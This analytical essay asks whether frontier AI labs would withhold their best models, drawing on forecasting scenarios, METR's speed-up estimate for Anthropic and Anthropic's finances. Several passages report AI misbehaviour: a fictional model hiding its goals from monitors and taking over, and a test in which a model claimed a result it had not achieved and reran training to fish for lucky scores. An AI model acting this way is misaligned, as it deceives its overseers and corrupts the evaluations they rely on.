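Kokotajlo's first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), contains almost no secrecy. Companies build chatbots and assistants, start-ups make products with them, and by 2023 the revenue covers the cost of training within about a year. The story stops in 2026, before AI has taken over AI research. In *AI 2027*, the withholding begins when models become more useful as researchers than as products, so it doesn't follow from a general belief of Kokotajlo's that labs hide things.

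Secrecy is far more important in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, but there the aim is to keep the models' weights and the methods for making them from China. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China can compete unless American labs greatly improve their security. He expects the US government to take charge by some time between late 2026 and 2028, when a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location. Until then, the labs sell their products and use the growing revenue to justify larger data centres.

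*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that the same reasoning would have predicted government takeovers of other important technologies that never happened. The leading labs are still commercial companies, though Aschenbrenner's forecast has two more years to come true. A government project may also come too late to keep much from China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might run such a project, concludes that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the American frontier labs.

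In Joshua Clymer's short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), a company called OpenEye has sold an agent, U2, that can operate a computer, and uses the stronger U3 to speed up its research. U3 develops goals of its own and hides them from the people who monitor it. It gains control of the company's data centre, and later helps to start a war and releases biological weapons. The AI's secrecy matters more here than the company's, because OpenEye's staff have full access to U3 and still don't know its goals.

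Official and think-tank scenarios tend to treat access to models as an open question. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists it as one of several "critical uncertainties", along with how concentrated AI development becomes and how long any company's advantage lasts. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sorts its five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "The Plateau", progress slows, and cheap models that people can download and run on their own machines spread widely. Withholding a model would achieve little in this scenario, because competitors would catch up before its owner could do much with it.

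However, sorting scenarios by the number of developers can hide whether those developers withhold their best models. One dominant company might sell its best model to everyone, while five evenly matched companies might all keep theirs in-house.

The AI Futures Project's second large scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), takes the opposite approach to *AI 2027* and describes what its authors think should happen. The US and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal bans rapid intelligence explosions and requires labs to publish what happens in their largest training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private. The deal also lets companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. In an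 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo contrasts this openness with today's AI projects, which hoard their secrets for competitive reasons.

Under this plan, a lab would publish a model's recipe but could still delay releasing a dangerous model for a year. Outsiders would know how the model was made and could judge the lab's reasons for waiting. Competitors would also get the recipe, so the plan can slow AI development only if governments control who has enough chips to use it.

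The Plan A scenario is deliberately optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* explains that America makes only good choices in it, while everyone else behaves as they naturally would. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee calls the publication rule "a very tall order", because powerful companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the US would lose much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system in which outside auditors inspect the labs.

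| Scenario | What is withheld, and from when | Main motive | On sale meanwhile | Who is told | What ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Nothing central to the story | None | Chatbots, assistants and apps | The public | Does not arise |
| *Situational Awareness* | Weights and methods, fully from 2026–28 | Staying ahead of China | The labs' commercial models | US security officials | An American lead secure enough to share the benefits |
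| Clymer's story | U3, while it speeds up research | Faster research | U2 | OpenEye's staff at first | U3's takeover |
| *AI 2027* | The best model, from January 2027 | Faster research | Older and smaller models | About 250 people | A leak in October 2027 |
| The Plateau | Little of lasting value | None | Cheap models, many of them open | The public | Does not arise |
| *AI 2040* | Little research, once the deal is in force | Safety and a slower pace | Models from several countries | The public | The US–China deal |

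### Which endings need secrecy

UberTool's plan fails without secrecy. If competitors can copy its tools or learn from its products, they improve too, and the company never gets the cost advantage it was waiting for. Aschenbrenner's preferred ending also requires secrecy, but only about weights and methods. A lab can sell access to a model through its own servers while keeping the weights secret, so in principle the United States could stay ahead of China even with its best model on the market. The main risk would be a competitor distilling the model.

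The AI takeovers in Clymer's story and in *AI 2027* depend much less on what the company sells. In both, training gives a model goals that its developers didn't intend, and the developers can't prove it in time. If OpenEye had sold access to U3, U3 would have had the same goals and many more computers to work from. In *AI 2027*, the public learns about the most dangerous model in October, but AI still takes over afterwards in one ending.

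Openness could still improve the odds. Thousands of outside researchers might notice something that ten alignment staff had missed, and voters might demand a halt sooner. But an open release would also give competitors a stronger model for their own research, and one of them might be more careless. *AI 2040* gets its better ending by combining openness with a limit on the speed of research, which publication alone would not provide.

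Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of people. Hanson answered that the AIs would rely on laws and institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to wreck them by turning on humans. Neither position depends on whether labs release their models. Doubts about the withholding in *AI 2027* are therefore not grounds for dismissing its takeover, though they are a good reason to doubt any story in which a single company ends up in charge of the world.

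## What does a lab gain by keeping its best model in-house?

A lab that gives its best model to its own researchers can build the next one sooner. In *AI 2027* this is the main reason for withholding, and METR has estimated the size of the effect at Anthropic. But a lab gets most of this benefit even if it starts selling the model the same day, so the speedup alone doesn't explain why it would stop selling. Releasing a model also takes chips and staff time, helps competitors and attracts unwelcome attention.

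### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves.

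METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's benchmark index, the same kind of score that Kaplan later published for three internal models. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. METR also had evidence besides the index, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as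 it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic might have sped up for reasons other than AI help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

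Readers have to take this 80% figure on trust because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra's colleagues at METR wrote the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that competitors could use the details to speed up their own research.

In August, Anthropic had publicly given a slightly lower figure, putting the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa notes that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version of its August report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed that threshold,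 and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In May 2026, METR had already criticised a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the survey was small, offered too few possible answers and framed its questions poorly, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research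 substantially before automating it completely. A lab could gain from withholding a model that only speeds up research, so overlooking this would make the incentive to withhold seem further off than it is.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Anthropic's staff tend to quote gains much larger than twofold, but most of these figures measure something other than productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produces per day, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must be making Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good as the old, but others at METR disagree.

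People's own estimates vary even more. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at work. In a METR (2026) survey, people typically said that AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

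| What the figure measures | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced per engineer per day at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times the level before coding agents | Anthropic |
| How much faster Anthropic staff feel, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff polls, in Brinsa |
| Value of survey participants' work with AI tools | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 times | METR |

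Cotra explains how the second and last rows could both be right. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training compute, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the labour. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast, a lab would therefore need four to nine times as much research labour. Ideas also get harder to find, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

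Ten is close to the staff's figure of twelve, but I wouldn't read much into the match, because Cotra chose the equal weights for simplicity and the staff voted with emoji.

### How Anthropic compares with OpenBrain

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sells Agent-1, which gives the company a progress multiplier of 1.5, and withholds Agent-2, which gives it a multiplier of 3. METR's figure of 2 isn't directly comparable to these multipliers because it covers all progress, including progress from computing power and from causes other than AI.

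Roughly, if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. If computing power supplies half of normal progress and hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving 2.6 times as fast, since the average of 1 and 2.6 is 1.8. The same calculation converts METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into multipliers of about 1.5 to 4.2. This places Anthropic in October 2026 between Agent-1 and a little beyond Agent-2, with the central estimate close to Agent-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the story's schedule. With a multiplier of 2.6, a lab that released nothing for six months would make about 11 months of overall progress, compared with 17 in the story.

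Anthropic has reached this speed with models that are still poor researchers on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a recent method invented by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

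GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, Epoch credited it with 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models fell short of the human paper's result, even though their training data probably included the paper.

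In a separate test, agents tackled questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the work. Salvaggio reports that the agents could do the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that success on tasks with easily checked answers doesn't show that agents can do research where nobody has defined success in advance.

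These tests are compatible with METR's estimate because METR was measuring people working with AI help. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more. A person still chooses which experiments to run. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". Agent-2 has a similar weakness in the story.

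So Anthropic may already have about the multiplier at which OpenBrain stops selling. Anthropic has kept selling new models, including Fable 5.2, which suggests that a high multiplier isn't enough to make a lab withhold its models.

### Using a model and selling it

A lab can run copies of the same model for its researchers and its customers at the same time, and Anthropic's research sped up in a year when it did this. Withholding a model therefore benefits a lab only by avoiding the downsides of releasing it.

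Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the burden of releasing a model will rise sharply just as the benefits fall. As research speeds up, preparing a product will delay more important work, and each release may provoke a stronger public reaction. A lab that believes it is close to superintelligence will also care less about selling today's models. Patel expects the leading labs to stop offering customers anything close to what they use themselves, and proposes a rule to prevent it. Each step of this argument needs to be tested separately, and so do two drawbacks of any release, the chips that customers use and the help that competitors get.

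### Chips for customers or for research

Researchers can't use chips that are serving customers, and their demand for chips is growing quickly. OpenAI's heaviest internal users each went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. At $7,000 a day, that is $1.75 million per researcher over a year of 250 working days. A heavy user at a corporate customer costs about $100,000 a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised by 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*.

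There is no independently verified figure for how a lab divides its chips. Compute allocation was one of the three measurements Anthropic shared in September. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of what a full disclosure might look like. In the example, 64% of compute goes to making models more capable, 21% to serving customers, 4% to checking customers' use for abuse, and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The example illustrates a policy proposal, and Dean and Larsen both worked on *AI 2027*, so the example isn't independent evidence for that scenario. The share for serving customers is a little below the 28% that Dean gave for 2026 in the scenario's supplement.

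If a lab with this split shut out all its customers and moved their chips to capabilities research, along with the chips that check for abuse, that research's share of compute would rise from 64% to 89%, an increase of 39%. In Cotra's simple model, algorithms would then improve about 18% faster, because the square root of 1.39 is about 1.18. That is small next to the 2.6-fold gain the lab may already get from using its own models. Growth would also soon provide the same extra compute anyway. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). At that rate, and with the same split, its spending on research compute rises by 39% in about three months.

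A lab is more likely to consider moving a few of its chips than all of them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so 1% of its compute was worth about $100 million. SemiAnalysis puts the profit margin on pay-per-use API access above 85%. If compute makes up the other 15% of the price, $100 million of compute brings in about $670 million in sales.

If Anthropic moved those chips to research, it would gain $100 million of research compute and lose $670 million that it could have spent on renting more. SemiAnalysis says Elon Musk's xAI rents chips to Anthropic at three to four times the market rate. Even at four times the market rate, $670 million would rent compute worth about $167 million at normal prices. Anthropic would therefore get more research compute by keeping the customers, unless it had to pay more than about 6.7 times the market rate. I have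 ignored staff and other costs, which would make keeping the customers somewhat less attractive.

The answer can reverse in two cases. First, some customers pay much less than the usage price. A $200 monthly subscription can give a heavy user $8,000 to $12,000 of usage, which at the same margin costs the lab $1,200 to $1,800 to provide. Dropping those users would save chips and money. Second, the lab may be unable to rent more chips at any price, at least for a few months. Anthropic could also lose chips it already rents from xAI, because the contract lets xAI take them back at 90 days' notice.

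But even a lab that badly needs chips doesn't have to withhold its best model. It can charge more for the model, limit how much each customer uses, or sell a smaller distilled version, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. Withholding the model also frees no chips if customers keep using an older one that needs just as many. A chip shortage is therefore a better reason to expect high prices and smaller models than to expect no release at all.

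### Staff time

Patel notes that before a release, a lab has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers rarely need, such as making animated videos or slides. For a lab racing its rivals, all of this slows down work on the next model.

This step is partly right. Anthropic's researchers still choose the experiments, so the best ones' time remains scarce, and a month spent preparing a launch is a loss. But some launch work is done by people such as lawyers, who couldn't replace a top researcher, and AI can do some of it, such as writing the code for a new interface. What a lab gives up to release a model also doesn't have to grow as fast as its research does.

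Patel also argues that before a lab lets a model build its successor, it must solve every problem it would have to solve to make the model safe for the public. If that were entirely true, a careful lab would save no safety work by keeping its model in-house. I think Patel overstates the overlap, because a model used only by a lab's own staff doesn't need a filter that stops strangers from making biological weapons. The lab does have to monitor the model for deceptive behaviour either way.

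Much of the work of launching a model is the same no matter how good the model is. A lab that starts producing a new model every month instead of every three months would need about three times as many launches a year to sell them all. It would probably skip some, and customers might get only every third model. They would be behind the lab's best model for part of the time, but they would still get new ones. The staff time that launches take is therefore a better argument for skipping some releases than for stopping them altogether.

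### What competitors can learn

Once a model is on sale, a competitor can distil it by training its own model on the outputs. Those outputs are worked examples of what a better model would do, so even without the weights or the training recipe, the competitor can skip much of the expensive trial and error that the first lab went through.

A lab can make distillation harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, limiting how many questions each account can ask, and closing suspicious accounts. It can't prevent distillation altogether, because the useful answers customers pay for are also good training data. If the lab sells only a small model, competitors can copy only what that model can do. Only withholding the large model fully protects it from distillation, and someone could still steal the weights.

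Distillation also takes time. Suppose a lab releases a model three months after its staff start using it, and a competitor needs four more months to make a good copy. By then the original is seven months old, and at Anthropic's estimated speed, the lab would have made more than 12 months of ordinary progress in those seven months. The copy could still take sales from the lab, but the competitor would still be behind. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies that are far behind.

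Close competitors have more to gain from using the model in their own research. The benefit of denying them access depends on the capability gap. Suppose the best model on sale gives any lab a multiplier of 2.3, and the withheld model gives 2.6. Overall progress then runs at 1.8 times the normal speed for the leader and 1.65 times for a competitor using the public model. After three months, the leader has pulled ahead by only about two weeks of ordinary progress. If the multipliers were 3 and 10, it would pull ahead by ten and a half months in the same time. Both pairs of numbers are invented, and the competitor's own internal models would reduce the advantage. But they show why a lab might sell its best model for years and then stop when the gap widens.

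A lab could release its model and still deny competitors this help. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, mainly so that foreign adversaries can't use them for it. Customers in other fields would lose little, but outside researchers would lose a useful tool, and competitors could still distill the model.

Anthropic worries about helping competitors. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Yet it sells models that other developers can use, so for now it seems to care more about hiding its methods than its models. That fits Aschenbrenner's kind of secrecy better than OpenBrain's.

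### Public and government reaction

Patel thinks new releases may become very unpopular once AI can do whole white-collar jobs, which he expects within a year or two. If each launch puts another group of people out of work, politicians may act against the company. Research kept inside the lab wouldn't have that effect, or not as soon.

This forecast describes a political risk that labs mostly don't face yet, since Patel also says that AI has not automated such jobs end to end. It is plausible, because a product that replaces accountants would give voters a specific company to blame. But secrecy is politically risky too. In *AI 2027*, the news of Agent-4 causes more trouble for OpenBrain than any of its products did, partly because it comes as a surprise.

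So far the labs have also acted as though attention is good for them. In his earlier essay, Patel describes AI companies announcing hundreds of mathematical results, which he regards partly as advertising for future models. In one case, an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A company trying to hide how good its models were would be unlikely to publicize such results, but a company might do so if it wanted the public to admire a model it had no immediate plans to sell. A mathematical proof doesn't take anyone's job, so a lab can show off its best model this way and still avoid the reaction Patel describes.

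### Do the benefits of release fall?

The last step of Patel's argument is that a lab will earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of today's AI. I find this the weakest step as it applies now. A better model is worth more to customers, so a lab gives up more money by withholding it. The benefit of selling falls only relative to the prize for finishing first, and only if giving up sales helps the lab finish first.

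The chip example suggests that a lab often wouldn't gain by keeping its best model in-house. As long as the lab can turn sales into more chips, its customers are funding its research. But chips take time to order and install, so those bought with revenue from the last three months of a race may not be running before it ends. A lab might therefore reasonably keep its customers until it is confident that it has reached those last months, then give them up.

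A lab can't easily tell when that moment has come. Earlier this year Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030, possibly as early as next year. METR, as Lorica notes, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from speeding up further over the next year, but that finding doesn't establish a date. A lab that stopped selling two years too early would damage the business that pays for its chips. Executives who are unsure of the timing therefore have a reason to keep releasing models, even if they agree with Patel about the potential gain.

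### Users, recruits and reputation

A lab also learns from its users, though perhaps less than it used to. In Dean and Larsen's example, about a tenth of the compute that serves customers also contributes to training. Labs can buy training data instead. SemiAnalysis expects them to spend over $10 billion on it this year, with single high-quality software tasks selling for more than $10,000. Buying data makes it easier for a lab to do without customers. OpenBrain, for example, pays people to record themselves doing long tasks.

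Unexpected findings from public use are harder to buy. Millions of people use a released model in ways its makers never considered, and some of what they find would worry the lab's own researchers. Patel counts this among the main benefits of release because it helps labs correct their models' behaviour before building on them. Staff who use the model mainly for coding and experiments would miss many of these faults. However, a lab in a hurry may not care how its model behaves in medical settings if it only wants the model to do AI research.

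Withholding a model could help or hurt recruitment. Some researchers want the public to use what they make, while others may join a lab because its staff can use a model that nobody else has. Researchers also want chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Google rented out computing power on long contracts without keeping the right to take it back, which left its own researchers short, and top people left Google DeepMind. This is a reason to give chips to researchers rather than customers. But if hiring really was the biggest cause of Anthropic's speed-up, as one of its researchers told METR, then a withholding policy that drove good people away could slow a lab down more than the extra chips would speed it up.

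A lab's reputation depends less on releases than it did when a product was the only way to show what a model could do. A proof that anyone can check is convincing even if the model that produced it is secret. But outsiders can't test most other claims about an unreleased model themselves, such as that it is safe or only slightly better than the one on sale. They need an evaluator such as METR, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions had made METR's own work harder to check.

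## Can a lab pay its bills without selling its best model?

Frontier research costs a leading lab tens of billions of dollars a year, and most labs have no other business to pay for it. Their customers want the best model available and can easily switch to a competitor. A lab that stops selling its best model should therefore lose customers, then the money for chips, and then its lead, because competitors that kept selling will have more to spend on research. If this is right, no company could withhold its best model for long, as OpenBrain does in 2027.

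Anthropic's accounts are one way to check this, and the company published them on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must publish this kind of prospectus, which describes its finances and risks, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's shares started trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collected the revenue figures from the October prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the third-quarter results after Anthropic added them on 2 November. Three of the quarterly figures below are approximate because they come from subtracting the other quarters from half-year or annual totals.

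| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion | About 110% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About 75% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.1 billion | About 50% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | About 130% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

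In early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million, but in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

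Running models for customers is a small part of the cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on this in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and much of the remaining 85 cents pays for research, so the objection is right that customers are funding the next model.

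But Anthropic also has a great deal of money that didn't come from customers. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at $146.6 billion by the end of September, including a credit line it could draw on. In November, Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brought in $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Including the shares that existing owners sold, the sale raised $81.3 billion, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls a record.

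Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. Parekh counted roughly $800 billion in compute commitments as of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a total of $900.9 billion from a later amendment, covering all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

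Anthropic can't easily get out of these deals. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at $630 billion of them and found that Anthropic must pay about 70% even if it doesn't use the capacity. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone at least $276.2 billion on those terms. But Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so payments are delayed if a data centre opens late.

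Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future sales as of June. At the third quarter's pace, that is less than two months of revenue. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

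Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. If it orders too little, it may lose customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. Even that cautious forecast presumably assumes that Anthropic keeps releasing competitive models.

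### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI depended more on its investors in 2025 than Anthropic does now. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Customers covered less than 40% of the costs, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. If OpenAI had sold nothing all year, it would have had to find $34 billion elsewhere instead of $21 billion.

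These figures are old for such a fast-growing business. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and OpenAI's accounts may have changed a lot too. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public in 2027, and its prospectus would then allow a proper comparison.

Google depends less on selling AI models because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. It could keep its best Gemini model in-house without losing its main source of income, though it would still want good AI in its search engine. It also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which has promised Google's cloud business about $121 billion and plans to lease, through the chip company Broadcom, about $161 billion of systems built on Google's chips. Google would receive some of that money even if it never sold another model. The objection that a lab must sell its best model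 to pay its bills therefore applies mainly to labs that sell little besides AI.

### How long would Anthropic's cash last?

Suppose Anthropic had stopped releasing better models on 1 October 2026 but kept selling its existing ones. The prospectus doesn't forecast this case, but we can make a rough forecast with the following assumptions.

- Anthropic starts with $226 billion, which is the $146.6 billion it could draw on at the end of September plus the $79.4 billion from its share sale. This treats the credit line as cash and leaves out fees, interest and tax. It also leaves out up to $12.2 billion of extra shares that the banks could buy, and a separate $26 billion share placement that Anthropic planned.
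- Revenue stays at $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year.
- Anthropic pays all its commitments on time, cancels nothing and buys no other compute. It pays $70.7 billion in the first year. The other $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 is spread evenly, at about $117 billion a year.
- Everything else costs $18 billion a year. Nolan reports an adjusted profit margin of 15% for the third quarter, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge. This implies costs of about $14.4 billion for the quarter. Compute was nearly $10 billion of that, leaving about $4.5 billion for staff and other expenses.
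- Nobody lends or invests any more money.

In the first year, Anthropic takes in $68 billion and spends about $89 billion, so it loses $21 billion. From October 2027, it spends $135 billion and loses $67 billion a year. It runs out of cash in October 2030, four years after its last release.

The assumption of flat sales is probably too optimistic, since competitors would keep improving. The table adds two cases in which sales fall every quarter from January 2027, and one in which Anthropic stops selling altogether. The middle column shows when the company would no longer have enough cash for a year of compute at the later rate of $117 billion. Financial trouble would probably start around then, because suppliers and lenders would act before the cash ran out.

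| Sales after 1 October 2026 | Less than a year's compute money left | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at $17 billion a quarter | January 2029 | October 2030 |
| Falling 10% a quarter | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Falling 25% a quarter | April 2028 | March 2029 |
| None at all | November 2027 | October 2028 |

Even with no sales, Anthropic could pay its bills for two years, mostly because it has raised so much money and its largest bills come later. If the later bills rise steadily from 2026 to 2030 instead of being spread evenly, the cash lasts only one to three months longer in each case.

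The example is pessimistic in some ways, because a company in this position would try to cancel the contracts it could, delay others or rent its spare chips to someone else. It could also use those chips for its own research, which is what a lab in the scenarios wants. But the money would run out sooner if Anthropic needed more compute than it has already ordered, as Mowshowitz expects (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

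Anthropic would need sales of about $34 billion a quarter to cover $135 billion a year, which is twice its sales in the third quarter of 2026. Two more quarters of 47% growth would be enough. Its commitments therefore look manageable if it keeps growing, but without that growth they look ruinous within a few years. The objection that a lab must sell its best model to pay its bills is strong against a lab that plans to withhold its models for four years, but weak against one that needs to withhold them for nine months.

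### How fast would customers leave?

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence. Mowshowitz thinks people disliked several of its Opus models during this period and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Nolan reports that discounts and lower prices on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Most of the less satisfied customers stayed, or others replaced them.

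Anthropic's customers may not be loyal. The whole market was growing, which can hide a loss of share, and Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout. A year with no improvement would test their loyalty much more. Many of them use Claude for programming, where a better model saves them money immediately and a competitor's model can do the same job.

The pressure to release also depends on competitors, because customers can't leave for a better model if nobody sells one. If OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their best systems, each would lose fewer customers than if it did so alone. This could happen without an agreement if they reached the same stage of research at about the same time or had the same safety worries. But the arrangement would be fragile, because the third-best lab could win many of their customers by releasing a model slightly better than the ones they still sold, as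 OpenBrain's competitors threaten to do in July 2027.

### Selling something else

A lab that withholds its best model can keep selling older ones, and it has room to cut prices because serving a dollar of sales costs 15 cents. If Anthropic halved its prices and its serving costs stayed the same, it would still keep 70% of each dollar it took in after paying those costs. Price cuts can slow the loss of customers, but Anthropic would need twice as much usage to earn the same revenue, and it would still have to pay for $117 billion of compute a year.

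A lab would keep more customers by selling a smaller version of its best model, because it could improve that version whenever competitors caught up. OpenBrain does this with Agent-3-mini. The flat-sales case might then be about right, or even too pessimistic, since customers would still get a better product from time to time.

Selling a version with added safeguards can also lose a lab some sales. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Claude Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker quarter. But a company selling Fable is offering nearly all of its best model's abilities, so it loses far fewer sales than it would by offering an old model.

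A restricted release at a very high price is less promising as a main source of income. Rijo reports that about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the previous year. To replace $68 billion of annual revenue, those customers would have to pay an average of about $270 million a year. Some banks and governments might pay that much for a model that finds security flaws nobody else can find, but it's hard to believe that 250 customers would.

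The lab could also keep the model to itself and sell the results. A customer would describe the software it needed, and the lab would use the model to write it and deliver the finished program. Competitors would have less to distil, since they would see only the final product. This would fit the scenarios well, because the public still couldn't use the best model.

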